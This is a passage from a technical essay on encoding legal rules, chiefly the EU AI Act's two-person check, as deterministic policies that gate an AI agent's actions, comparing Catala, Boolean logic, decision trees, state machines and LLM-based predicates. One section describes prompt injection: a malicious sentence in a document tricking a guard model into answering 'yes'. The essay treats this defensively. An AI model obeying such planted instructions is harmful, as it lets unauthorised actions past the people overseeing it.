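Treating the duties as facts does not solve the problem. If there is a dog, the first rule then produces a duty not to have a fence and the second produces a duty to have one, so the owner cannot satisfy both. A more sensible reading is that the owner has broken the ban on dogs, which still applies, but the second rule overrides the ban on fences. An encoder can express this by splitting the first rule into a ban on dogs and a ban on fences, and giving the second rule priority over the ban on fences only.

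| Situation | Plain Boolean encoding | Separate duties with priorities |
|---|---|---|
| No dog, no fence | Complies | Complies |
| Fence, no dog | Violation | Breaks the ban on fences |
| Dog, no fence or sign | Violation | Breaks the ban on dogs and the duty to have a fence and sign |
| Dog, fence and sign | Violation | Breaks only the ban on dogs |

The error comes from reducing several duties to one verdict, so an encoder using Boolean expressions can avoid it by writing a separate expression for each duty, such as "a fence and sign are required if *d*". But the encoder then has to work out how the duties interact and write the result into each expression by hand.

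The AI Act contains duties of this kind. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to believe its high-risk system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. An engine that returned only "compliant" or "non-compliant" could not distinguish a provider that recalled the system the same day from one that did nothing. This distinction matters less for a gate that checks an agent's tool calls, since the gate is meant to prevent the first breach, but it still matters once the gate has failed and somebody has to decide what to do next.

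Some legal languages do not handle such cases either. Wiles thinks formal logic is needed most for reasoning about violations, but has not implemented it.

### Article 14(5) after an amendment

In Catala, the two-person rule can define how many confirmations an action needs. The following code omits the declarations and assumes that the action rests on a high-risk biometric identification:

```
# Article 14(5), first subparagraph
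label general
definition confirmations_needed equals 2

# Article 14(5), second subparagraph
label waiver
exception general
definition confirmations_needed
  under condition exempt_use and check_disproportionate
  consequence equals 0
```

Another rule then allows the action if at least that many different qualified people have confirmed the identification.

Now suppose the EU amends the article so that one qualified person is enough if somebody's life is in immediate danger. The encoder adds the new exception below the text of the amendment and leaves the existing code alone:

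```
label emergency
exception general
definition confirmations_needed
  under condition danger_to_life
  consequence equals 1
```

The Boolean version was "(not *B*) or (*L* and *D*) or *T*", where *B* means that the action rests on a biometric match, *L* and *D* together describe the exception, and *T* means that two qualified people have confirmed the match. Let *E* mean that there is a danger to life and *O* that at least one qualified person has confirmed. The amended version is:

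*allow* = (not *B*) or (*L* and *D*) or *T* or (*E* and *O*)

This edit is even shorter than the one in Catala. The two versions differ when both exceptions apply, for example if police are searching for a kidnapped child in a country whose law waives the two-person check.

| Does the waiver apply? | Is there a danger to life? | Confirmations needed in Catala | Confirmations needed in the Boolean version |
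|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Conflict error | 0 |

The Boolean version applies the more lenient exception because "or" needs only one true term. That may be what the legislature wanted, but nobody has decided it. If the emergency rule should prevail, the Catala encoder changes "exception general" to "exception waiver" in the new code, which ranks the emergency rule above the other two. The Boolean encoder has to change the old exception to "*L* and *D* and not *E*". This is easy with two exceptions, but with twenty, a new exception that overrides the rest could require twenty edits, using terms from other parts of the statute.

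Catala's strictness could also delay the police in the situation the amendment was meant to speed up, if the engine refuses an action whenever the program stops with an error. Under the rules that Merigoux and colleagues published in 2021, the program stops even if the exceptions agree. If the amendment had waived the check in emergencies, both exceptions would require zero confirmations, and the Boolean version would correctly allow the action while Catala reported a conflict. An SMT solver could also find the overlap in the Boolean version in advance, but only if somebody thought to check whether *L*, *D* and *E* can all be true.

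### Who can write and check the code

The usual objection to these languages is that very few people know both the law and the formalism. Wiles illustrates the problem with a rule that people who have blond hair or are not wearing a tie ought to leave the room. In the logic behind DAPRECO, this rule becomes a formula with eight variables, and Wiles concludes that "no lawyer will ever write it".

Catala is easier to read, but encoding a statute in it is still slow. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to encode about 15% of section 121. They had to settle questions that a reader of the statute might pass over, such as whether the periods of owning a home and living in it have to overlap. They also had to consider every possible situation, not just the common ones. Catala's handbook recommends that government agencies do the same, because otherwise people with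 complicated cases are left with a separate, manual process.

Merigoux and colleagues want programmers, not lawyers, to write Catala, with a lawyer alongside to check each step. In the French administration they studied, lawyers first wrote a specification in ordinary language, and programmers turned it into code, often without looking at the statute. The specifications left so much unclear that programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers.

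The main reply to the objection is that lawyers can review code they could not write, provided it follows the structure of the statute. In Catala, each paragraph of law stands directly above the code that implements it, so a lawyer who knows the paragraph can check a few lines at a time. *Catala* (2022), an article in the bulletin of France's computer science society, contrasts this with an expression from the tax administration's existing code. Only the person who wrote that expression could say which article of law it represents. The lawyers who reviewed the PROLEG encoding of the GDPR similarly preferred one main rule per article, with material from other articles in separate sub-rules.

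Code that matches a statute's structure does not settle what the statute means where it is ambiguous. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) includes a version of section 121 in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can run. This version follows the Catala team's choice between two readings of the section, although either language could have expressed the other reading.

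Some statutes are also hard to encode paragraph by paragraph. In the British Nationality Act, section 47 makes a child legitimate if the parents marry after the birth, and a man counts as the father only of his legitimate children. Whether someone is a parent therefore depends on the date. Sergot and colleagues had to add a date to every rule that mentioned parents, even for sections long before section 47. They found that how easy a change was depended largely on luck. Catala's exceptions would help if a later section changed the result of an earlier one, but not if the later section required a fact that the encoder had left out of the original definition.

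There is little evidence on how well lawyers can check such code. Catala's entry in OCaml's software catalogue, *package catala*, describes the language as designed so that lawyers can certify the code as correct. Merigoux and colleagues tested a milder version of this claim on 18 French law students who had never programmed. After a short introduction, the students read the code for the first paragraph of section 121 and answered questions about it, then answered the same questions again after 15 minutes of discussion with the researchers. Their answers became much more positive. But the researchers had planted an error, a reversed inequality sign, and only two of the seven students who finally said they could certify the code had spotted it. Merigoux and colleagues consider this encouraging after only a two-hour crash course in Catala, although it means the other five were willing to vouch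 for incorrect code.

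## The case that legal terms need judgement

Even a lawyer fluent in Catala would still have to decide whether Anna is competent to confirm a match. Every encoding of Article 14(5) so far leaves that decision to someone else. Sceptics argue that any format would do the same, because a deterministic rule only moves a hard legal question into its inputs without answering it.

If two managers disagree about Ben, the engine will allow the caption for one and refuse it for the other, and both logs will show a correct application of the rule.

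Advocates can fairly reply that applying rules correctly matters too. A busy editor could overlook that the first two confirmations both came from Anna, while the engine would detect this. But the accuracy of the engine's result about Ben still depends on somebody's judgement of him.

### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture, that no definition anticipates every case, in *Verifiability* (1945). He imagined a substance that passes every known chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. The definition of gold does not settle whether this is gold, because nobody had such a substance in mind when defining the word. Waismann distinguished open texture from ordinary vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people hesitate over everyday piles of sand, whereas hardly anyone hesitates over everyday gold. A more exact definition can reduce vagueness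 but cannot remove open texture.

H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule banning vehicles from a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that legislators cannot settle all such cases in advance because they do not know what the future will bring and have not decided what they want in situations they never considered. When a toy car does turn up, somebody has to choose between keeping the park quiet and letting children enjoy their toys there.

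The words "separately verified" in Article 14(5) can raise the same problem. Suppose Anna and Ben never speak, but each uploads the footage to the same face-search website and copies its answer. Two people have confirmed the match, yet a single error by the website would mislead both. The state machine would move to Two and allow the caption, but whether it should depends on what the legislature wanted the second check to achieve.

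Adding definitions helps less than one might hope. Schnitzer and colleagues describe how the European Commission issued guidelines in February 2025 to clarify the AI Act's definition of an AI system. The guidelines exclude some systems because of their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output, but do not define how limited that capacity must be.

Hart thought people could apply most rules to most cases without asking an official, which suggests encoding the clear cases and sending the rest to a person. But a program cannot recognise the unclear cases unaided. If an encoder defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, the toy car meets both conditions, and the program rejects it as it would a lorry. The program will refer toy cars to a person only if the encoder has already thought of them and written a test for them.

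### Rules, standards and who fills them in

Lawyers call "do not drive above 90 kilometres an hour" a rule and "do not drive at an unreasonable speed" a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that the difference is when the law's content is decided. Legislators decide most of a rule's content before anyone acts, while a court or official decides most of a standard's content afterwards, for the case at hand.

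Rules therefore cost more to write and less to apply. Suppose a rule costs *W*ᵣ to write and *c*ᵣ per case to apply, and a standard costs *W*ₛ and *c*ₛ. In a simplified version of Kaplow's argument, the rule is cheaper once the number of cases *n* is large enough:

*n* > (*W*ᵣ − *W*ₛ) / (*c*ₛ − *c*ᵣ)

If the archive pays lawyers 6,000 euros to define a qualified reviewer, each later check might cost 1 euro. Without a definition, each check might take 61 euros' worth of a manager's time. The archive would recover the cost of the definition after 100 checks, and an agent that publishes captions all day would soon reach that number.

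This calculation leaves out mistakes. Suppose the lawyers require a training certificate less than two years old. The engine then rejects an archivist with 20 years' experience whose certificate expired last week and accepts a newcomer who has a current certificate but learned little from the course. Kaplow's argument favours a rule only if such errors do less harm than the managers' time is worth.

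Who may make the choice also matters. An American agency that wants to adopt a binding new rule generally has to publish a draft and consider public comments. Danielle Keats Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers can change policy without taking these steps. Her main example is Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules between 2004 and 2007. One of them denied Medicaid, which is public health insurance, to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits. No law authorised those limits, and nobody had announced or debated them.

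Citron wanted agencies to publish their code, test it and keep records of how it reaches decisions. She also wanted them to have people apply standards and to automate only decisions that rules already govern. A private archive doesn't have to consult the public about its software, but its two-year limit would also be a legal condition that no legislature had approved.

### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how much harm such a condition can do. The scheme was meant to recover overpaid social security. According to Services Australia, which pays the benefits, the scheme compared recipients' reported income with tax office data. If it found an unexplained difference, it used averaging to calculate a debt.

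Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax data covered longer periods, so the program spread the total evenly over the fortnights. If the average exceeded what a person could earn before losing any benefit, the agency assumed an overpayment and raised a debt. Self-Employed Australia reproduces the explanation of this second step from the royal commission, a public inquiry that later investigated the scheme.

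Suppose Mary earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and then received benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Suppose also that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while employed | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Income per fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
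| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

The rule was faulty because a yearly average does not show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The arithmetic was correct, so a test comparing the program with its specification would have passed. Peter Whiteford, a social security expert quoted in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, called the method "completely flawed" because it assumed recipients had stable earnings all year. The government also lacked legal authority for it. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the Department of Social Services warned in early 2015 that the plan might need new legislation. The royal commission found that the proposal later put to cabinet was misleading. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019.

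The agency executed the scheme badly by sending out debts without checking them. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) reports that the commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts or notifying people of them during one phase. People who did not respond could face debt collectors and lose their tax refunds. The agency wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

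These faults need different remedies. An official who checked Mary's debt against the averaging rule would have approved it. Services Australia lists a "manual intervention process" among the scheme's early stages, so involving staff was evidently not enough to stop it. But a correct rule without review would still have produced false debts whenever the tax data were wrong.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends two ways to catch unlawful rules: every new policy proposal should state whether it requires a change in the law, and agencies should publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. For errors in individual cases, it recommends a clear path to a review. It also proposes a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

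Robodebt is weaker evidence against letting machines apply the law than it looks, though it is often cited as proof. "Income in this fortnight" has little open texture, and a payslip usually settles it. The Colorado errors Citron described also included plain departures from written law. Both cases support publishing and testing code more than they support keeping it away from law. Robodebt and the encoding of vague terms do share a temptation to replace a fact that is hard to obtain with one that is easy to obtain, as when an encoder replaces "necessary competence" with a certificate.

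### How people answer the AI Act's questions

Two studies of decision trees for the AI Act give more direct evidence, because their participants had to answer the questions the trees left open.

Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, built a tree of 20 questions from a draft of the Act. They tested it on 16 people working in AI-related fields, seven of whom had a legal background. Each person classified four AI systems without the tree and then four others with it. Half of the eight systems were obvious cases that the draft itself covered, such as a spam filter. The other half came from publications that described them as difficult.

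On the obvious cases, accuracy rose from 65.6% without the tree (21 of 32 answers) to 71.9% with it (23 of 32). Everyone used the tree second, after practising without it, so the study can't show that the tree caused this small gain.

Hanif and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Values below 0.67 are too low for even tentative conclusions.

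| Cases | Agreement without the tree | Agreement with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Difficult | 0.23 | 0.09 |

With the tree, people agreed somewhat more on the obvious cases and less on the difficult ones. The tree's first question is whether a system could "cause significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values", which is about as hard as any question in the Act. The researchers had counted a system that recognised patients' emotions as an obvious case. Nearly half of the people who classified it with the tree saw no significant breach of rights and arrived at "limited risk", while the others thought it might violate rights and arrived at "high risk". Both results followed correctly from the answers people gave.

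The tree by Schnitzer and colleagues avoids that opening question. They studied 78 employees of one industrial company with more than 100,000 staff. They watched 11 employees classify AI systems from their own work, and the other 67 used the tool alone.

Ten of the 11 observed users answered a follow-up survey, and five of them felt confident using the tool without help. Of the 67 unobserved users, 21 reported difficulty with at least one question. Nine of those 21 named the question about whether EU product law requires an outside body to assess the system (third-party conformity assessment).

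"Safety component" caused trouble because the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation define the term differently. An engineer who knows the machinery rules can apply the wrong definition without noticing. The wording of the tool's questions about prohibited practices also misled several users. They considered how somebody might misuse their system instead of what they intended it for, and often misclassified it as a result.

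The study measured the 67 users' behaviour and opinions, not their accuracy, so the number who reported difficulty, 21, is a poor guide to how many made errors. An engineer who confidently used the wrong definition of "safety component" would have reported no difficulty. Still, two-thirds of users got through without reporting any, so many of the Act's questions may be easier than the sceptics' examples suggest.

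### Letting a named person decide

The simplest way to handle a term like "necessary competence" is to have a person decide whether it applies and record the answer. The archive's head of research could sign a statement that Ben is competent because he has spent five years identifying politicians in footage, has taken a course on false matches, and can stop a publication. The engine would then treat the statement as a fact.

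Much of the checking can still be deterministic. The engine can check that the statement exists, that someone other than Ben with the right role signed it, and that it predates his confirmation. It can also require separate answers on competence, training and authority, so that a manager who thinks only about experience has to consider training and authority too, but it cannot check whether the answers are right.

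This works well for Article 14(5) because competence belongs mainly to the person. One judgement about Ben can cover thousands of captions, so the manager spends little time per decision. But whether he and Anna verified a match "separately" has to be judged for every match. If a manager had to do that, the agent would have to wait each time, and the manager would soon be tempted to approve everything.

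Written reasons make a judgement easier to challenge. If Ben confirms a false match, the politician's lawyer can ask why the archive considered him competent and who made that decision. Schnitzer and colleagues found that users appreciated having a text box to justify their answers, especially when they were unsure, even though the text had no effect on the result. However, an engine that requires a reason will accept "OK", so a person needs to read the reasons.

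People also have to recognise when they need help. The users in that study rated access to an expert above any other kind of support, but only six of the 67 clicked the button for an expert's contact details. A user who does not realise that "safety component" has two definitions has no reason to click it.

### Asking a language model a narrow question

A language model can answer such questions faster than a manager. Sapien, an agent engine by Tiffany and colleagues, does this with semantic predicates, which give a model a few pieces of text and a yes-or-no question about them. For the task "Summarise notes.md and email it to Alice", the model is given the notes and the proposed email and checks whether the summary is faithful. It is not given the rest of the agent's history, so an attacker has fewer places to hide instructions.

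The rest of the policy is deterministic. If a malicious sentence in the notes tricks the model into answering "yes", the agent can still send only one email, only to Alice, and only after reading the notes. In their security tests, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker could turn every answer into "yes", so they did not count the model's answers as a defence.

Models also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. In one task, a semantic predicate blocked a legitimate change to a "standing order" for rent because the test environment had stored it as a one-time payment. The researchers tell the model that writes the policies to use ordinary code wherever possible and keep semantic predicates for what code cannot check.

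For the archive, the question could be "Does this training record cover false matches by the system in use?" If a model wrongly answers "yes" about Ben, an unqualified reviewer gets through, but the engine still requires two different people. This protection remains because "and" joins the predicate to the other conditions for permission, so a wrong "yes" can only remove the restriction that the predicate added. A wrong "yes" is more dangerous in an exception. If a model wrongly answered that national law considers the two-person check disproportionate, the whole check would be waived for a police force. An encoder should therefore be much more willing to use a model to assess reviewers than to apply the exception.

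*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) gives the model a much larger share of the work. A model first reads an application's design documents and extracts rules about which inputs and outputs are allowed. Software turns these rules and some examples into a prompt, which security engineers review. A second model uses the prompt to label each input or output as acceptable or not and gives a short reason. The label has a fixed format, so ordinary code can use it to allow the message, block it or raise an alert.

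Only the step from label to action is deterministic. Kholkar and Ahuja tested the labels on two company systems, one for human resources and one for security staff, with 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each.

| Labelling model | Human resources: inputs | Human resources: outputs | Security: inputs | Security: outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 71% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 59% | 66% | 61% |
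| Gemma-1B | 40% | 32% | 42% | 41% |

Kholkar and Ahuja consider the GPT-4o results good enough for a first line of defence. The accuracy figures do not show how many errors let a violation through and how many blocked a harmless message, which matters a great deal for a legal rule. The models tested are also old or very small, and current ones would probably do better. Extracting the rules was harder still. The best model, o1, found 53.3% of the rules that security engineers had identified for the human resources system and 19.4% of those for the security system.

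Better scores on the AI Act itself also need careful interpretation. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, tested a system that looks up passages of the Act before classifying an AI system. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.87 for prohibited systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones. However, a language model had written the test cases to fit a given category, and for prohibited systems it was instructed to create cases that "explicitly violate" the Act. Real cases are seldom so clear, and a classifier that recognises flagrant violations may still do badly on less obvious cases, such as a system that monitors truck drivers for fatigue.

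For "necessary competence", a narrow question about a specific record is therefore safer than a prompt containing all of Article 14(5). The archive would still have to decide what the record must show. If it asks a model whether a course covered false matches, it is assuming that such a course is necessary, and somebody has to defend that choice.

### Grading the truth of each condition

Some researchers replace yes-or-no answers with degrees. *T-Norm Operators for EU AI Act Compliance Classification* (Laabs, 2026) formalises 14 rules from the AI Act. Each condition receives a score between 0 and 1, a formula combines the scores, and the rule applies if the result exceeds 0.5. A score of 0.6 for "makes decisions autonomously" expresses uncertainty about whether the system does so, not partial compliance with the law.

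Laabs compares three t-norms, which are formulas that extend "and" to numbers between 0 and 1. For two scores *a* and *b*, they are:

- Łukasiewicz: max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)
- Product: *a* × *b*
- Gödel: min(*a*, *b*)

All three formulas return 0 if either score is 0, so, unlike in a weighted sum, a high score on one condition cannot make up for another that certainly fails. They differ in how they treat moderate doubt. In one of Laabs's cases, a traffic management system scores 0.93 for being critical infrastructure, 0.88 for being a safety component and 0.61 for deciding autonomously. The Łukasiewicz formula gives 0.42, the product 0.499 and the Gödel formula 0.61. Only the Gödel formula classifies the system as high-risk, matching the label Laabs had assigned. Under the product formula, raising the last score from 0.61 to 0.62 would change the system's legal classification to high-risk.

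The full test used 1,035 descriptions of AI systems. The table shows the share that each formula classified correctly.

| Formula | Clear cases (630) | Marginal cases (325) | Borderline cases (80) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 96.3% | 56.9% | 25.0% | 78.5% |
| Product | 99.5% | 56.9% | 35.0% | 81.2% |
| Gödel | 100% | 54.5% | 85.0% | 84.5% |

The Gödel formula did best overall but produced eight false positives, whereas the other two produced none. Each formula missed between 152 and 223 systems that should have been in a higher category. Laabs attributes most errors to gaps in the rules, not to the choice of formula. For example, the encoded rule required an automated final decision, but the labels sometimes put a system in a higher category even though a person made that decision.

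These percentages measure agreement with Laabs, who assigned the correct labels without an independent legal review. The condition scores were also curated for the test, not taken from real documentation. The study shows that the choice of formula affects results, but it doesn't show which formula matches the law. Laabs leaves that to lawyers, who would have to decide for each rule whether it needs strong joint proof of all its conditions or only a reasonable case for each.

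Suppose the archive gives Ben 0.9 for competence, 0.6 for training and 0.9 for authority. The Łukasiewicz formula gives 0.4 and the product 0.486, so he fails under both, but the Gödel formula gives 0.6, so he passes. The arithmetic is deterministic, but the result depends on scores and a formula that somebody has to choose.

How an encoder divides a term can matter just as much. If "necessary competence" becomes five separate conditions and Ben scores 0.9 on each, the Łukasiewicz formula gives 0.5, which is not enough. With four such conditions it would give 0.6, and he would pass. The fifth condition changes the result, even though Ben meets it as well as the others and is no less competent.

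More fundamentally, Laabs's scores describe uncertainty about facts, but people may still disagree about Ben once they know the facts. Two managers can agree that he took a two-day course in March and still disagree about whether two days are enough. A training score of 0.6 does not settle that disagreement and makes it harder to notice, because a regulator cannot tell from the score whether the archive doubted that Ben attended the course or that the course was adequate.

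Whoever assigns the scores may also have a reason to want a particular result. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out that the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but neither the Act nor the Commission's guidance gives a method for calculating it. Providers can use an exemption in Article 6(3) to argue that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn that providers who also choose how to measure that risk may engage in "risk hacking", adjusting the measurement until their system falls below the threshold. A company that needs Ben to pass could similarly raise his training score from 0.6 to 0.7, which lifts the product from 0.486 to 0.567.

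## What each format can express and what the extra power costs

An encoder still has to choose a format for the rest of the rule, whoever judges Ben's competence. Some people want the weakest format that can express the rule, because the less a language can express, the more a program can work out about anything written in it. Programmers call this the rule of least power. AWS argues that rules for agents work at scale only if they are easier to reason about than the agents' behaviour. Advocates of stronger formats reply that a perfect analysis is little use if the format can't express the rule that matters, such as a daily limit on payments.

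### The same rule in different sizes

For a fixed set of yes-or-no facts, trees, tables and Boolean expressions can all express exactly the same rules. Ten facts can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and a rule allows or refuses each combination. A table can have a row for each combination, and a tree can test all ten facts on every path. A Boolean expression can describe each allowed combination with "and" and join the descriptions with "or". Rules can also use numbers, once a predicate such as "the amount is above 10,000" turns them into yes-or-no facts.

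The formats differ in how large the rule becomes. Take the rule "at least 5 of 10 conditions hold":

| Format | Smallest size | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 462 | Leaves (the ends of branches) |
| "Or" of "and" clauses | 252 | Clauses |
| Decision diagram | 30 | Questions |
| Counting machine | 6 | States |

**The tree.** A path can stop at the fifth "yes" or the sixth "no". It can't stop earlier, because the remaining answers could still change the result. Let *L*(*y*, *n*) be the number of leaves below a point where *y* more yeses or *n* more noes would settle the matter. The next answer lowers one of the two numbers, so:

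*L*(*y*, *n*) = *L*(*y* − 1, *n*) + *L*(*y*, *n* − 1), with *L*(0, *n*) = *L*(*y*, 0) = 1

The same addition generates Pascal's triangle, so *L*(*y*, *n*) = C(*y* + *n*, *y*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. At the top of the tree, *y* is 5 and *n* is 6, so the tree has C(11, 5) = 462 leaves. Asking the questions in a different order doesn't change the number of leaves, because the formula is the same for every order.

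When exactly five conditions hold, some clause must be true. That clause can't require a sixth condition, and it must require all five, because otherwise it would also be true when only four hold. Each set of five conditions therefore needs its own clause, and there are C(10, 5) = 252 such sets.

With five predicates per clause, the expression mentions predicates 1,260 times. Nested brackets shorten it. The nested version splits the predicates into two groups of five and requires at least *k* from one group and at least 5 − *k* from the other, for some *k* from 0 to 5. With each part written out as clauses, it has 5 + 25 + 50 + 50 + 25 + 5 = 160 mentions.

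A **decision diagram** is a tree whose branches may rejoin. Partway through, only the numbers of yeses (0 to 4) and noes (0 to 5) so far matter, so 5 × 6 = 30 questions are enough, compared with 461 in the tree. The four-question list for Article 14(5) was already a diagram, because questions 2 and 3 both led to question 4.

If each condition arrives only once, a finite state machine that receives the ten answers one by one needs six states, for 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and "5 or more" conditions that hold. If a condition can arrive twice, as Anna's confirmation did, the machine has to record which conditions have already held. There are 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 + 210 = 386 possible sets of up to four conditions, so with "5 or more" it needs 387 states.

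These numbers make the choice of format look more important than it usually is. Laws seldom require counting as many as five conditions. EU accounting law, for example, treats a company as small if it stays within two of three limits on its balance sheet, turnover and staff, and a decision tree for that rule has only C(4, 2) = 6 leaves. Real languages also have shortcuts for counting. A DMN table can list the ten conditions in ten rows and use the COLLECT hit policy to count the matches. In Cedar, an author can turn each condition into a 1 or a 0 and add them up.

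Sharing questions can also save little. Most decision diagrams have their questions in one fixed order, and a bad order can make the diagram much larger. Suppose a rule requires that at least one of ten reviewers is both trained and on duty. A diagram that deals with one reviewer at a time needs 20 questions. If the questions about everyone's training come first, it needs 2,046, because it has to keep track of every combination of trained reviewers.

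*Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) compares decision trees with decision diagrams on automatically generated controllers for machines. Ordinary decision diagrams, which break numbers into binary digits, were larger than trees. The researchers instead built diagrams from the tree's own predicates, reordered those predicates, and removed impossible paths, such as one requiring a temperature that is at most 19 but above 20. These changes closed 88% of the size gap on average, and in half of the cases the diagram was no larger than the tree. Legal rules may benefit more from sharing, since one requirement often applies to several groups, but these results give no reason to expect a reduction like the one from 461 to 30.

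### What needs memory, variables or an unlimited count

A stateless rule fails whenever identical requests call for different decisions because of what happened earlier, unless the application supplies that difference as a fact. Some rules that depend on history need very little memory. For example, a machine with two states can enforce a ban on outside email after an agent has opened a confidential file.

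A plain finite state machine works only if the encoder can list all the relevant histories in advance as a fixed set of states. The two-person rule for any number of reviewers did not meet this condition, so it needed a variable for the first reviewer's name. Tiffany and colleagues give another example, "refund the person who sent me money last week". The payee and the amount are unknown until the agent has read the list of transactions, so the encoder cannot write them into the states beforehand.

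A plain finite state machine can express some rules only with an impractical number of states. A cap of 10,000 euros, counted in cents, permits 1,000,001 different totals, and the machine needs a state for each. Adding one numeric variable to hold the total removes the need for these separate states.

Other rules are beyond any finite machine. One example is the rule that a shop's agent may never have issued more refunds than there have been sales. There are *m* + 1 refund-free histories with 0 to *m* sales, so in a machine with *m* states, two of them, with *i* and *j* sales (*i* < *j*), must end in the same state. If *j* refunds then follow, the machine gives the same answer for both histories, even though the refunds are lawful after *j* sales and unlawful after *i*. A variable that holds sales minus refunds solves the problem, as long as it can grow without limit. If the shop tracks at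 most 1,000 unrefunded sales, a finite machine is enough.

### When machines multiply

The first machine for Article 14(5) had four states: None, One, Two and Breach. Each identification needs its own copy of the machine. If the archive has ten identifications open at once, the state of the whole system combines the states of ten machines, so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities. With twenty there are about 1.1 trillion, and computer scientists call this growth state explosion.

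State explosion barely affects the rule engine, which stores ten positions and updates one of them when something happens. It becomes a problem when somebody wants to prove a fact about all ten together, such as that no sequence of events leaves more than three captions waiting for a second reviewer. A simple checker would have to visit every reachable combination of positions.

Two steps can reduce the number. A gate never lets a machine enter Breach, which leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. If the ten identifications are interchangeable, only the number in each state matters, which leaves C(12, 2) = 66 possibilities. The second step fails if the rule treats some identifications differently, such as those that concern minors.

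The same multiplication occurs in Sapien when an agent has several independent jobs. Its policy language has an operator that lets jobs overlap in any order, so the policy's author doesn't have to list the orders. Five jobs of two steps each can interleave in 10!/2⁵ = 113,400 ways. The compiled automaton has only 3⁵ = 243 states, because each job has three positions (not started, half done, done), but each additional two-step job triples that number.

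In *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) point out that the huge models in standard test collections usually come from a short description with a large number in it, such as the number of participants. Their method solves a few small versions exactly and uses a decision tree to extend the solution to large ones. In one example, a full list of decisions has 2*k* + 3 entries, where *k* can be any size, while the tree contains a single question. Checking small versions can also help find mistakes in rules, because an error that two reviewers can trigger will often reappear with fifty. But it can't prove that the version with fifty is free of errors.

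### How hard it is to check that two rules agree

Anyone who tidies up a rule wants to know that the new version does the same as the old one. AWS built its Cedar Analysis toolkit partly to check this. How hard this is to check depends heavily on the format.

| Format | Difficulty of checking equivalence | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Polynomial | Fast even for large trees |
| Boolean expressions | coNP-complete | Solvers are usually fast, with occasional bad cases |
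| Deterministic machines | Polynomial in the number of states | Fast, unless combining machines has made them enormous |
| Nondeterministic machines | PSPACE-complete | Often workable at moderate sizes |
| Machines with variables | Undecidable in general | Solvers settle many cases and never finish on others |
| First-order temporal logic | Undecidable | People limit the length of the history or write proofs |

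"Polynomial" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. To compare two trees, a program takes each pair of leaves, one from each tree, that give different decisions and checks whether any set of facts could lead to both. Two trees with 462 leaves each have at most 213,444 such pairs, which a computer can check quickly. Decision tables whose rows never overlap are also easy to compare, because a program can count the combinations each table allows and the combinations both allow. The UNIQUE hit policy therefore makes tables easier to compare as well as to read.

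For Boolean expressions, "coNP-complete" means that a difference between two expressions is easy to confirm once found, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time in the worst case. With 300 facts, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Solvers rarely need to try them all, because one contradiction can rule out a vast number at once. They routinely handle industrial formulas with many thousands of variables, and handwritten access-control policies are small by comparison.

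A machine is deterministic if each event leads from each state to exactly one next state. To compare two such machines, a program runs them side by side and records the pairs of states it reaches. Suppose the archive has only two reviewers, and somebody compares the faulty machine that counted log entries with one that has separate states for "only Anna" and "only Ben":

| Event | Machine that counts entries | Machine that separates reviewers |
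|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None |
| Anna confirms | One | Only Anna |
| Anna confirms again | Two | Only Anna |
| The deployer publishes | Two | Breach |

The two states in the last pair disagree, so the program has found the error and the exact sequence that causes it. One machine has four states and the other has five, so the program has at most 20 pairs to visit. A rule can therefore depend on history and still be easy to analyse.

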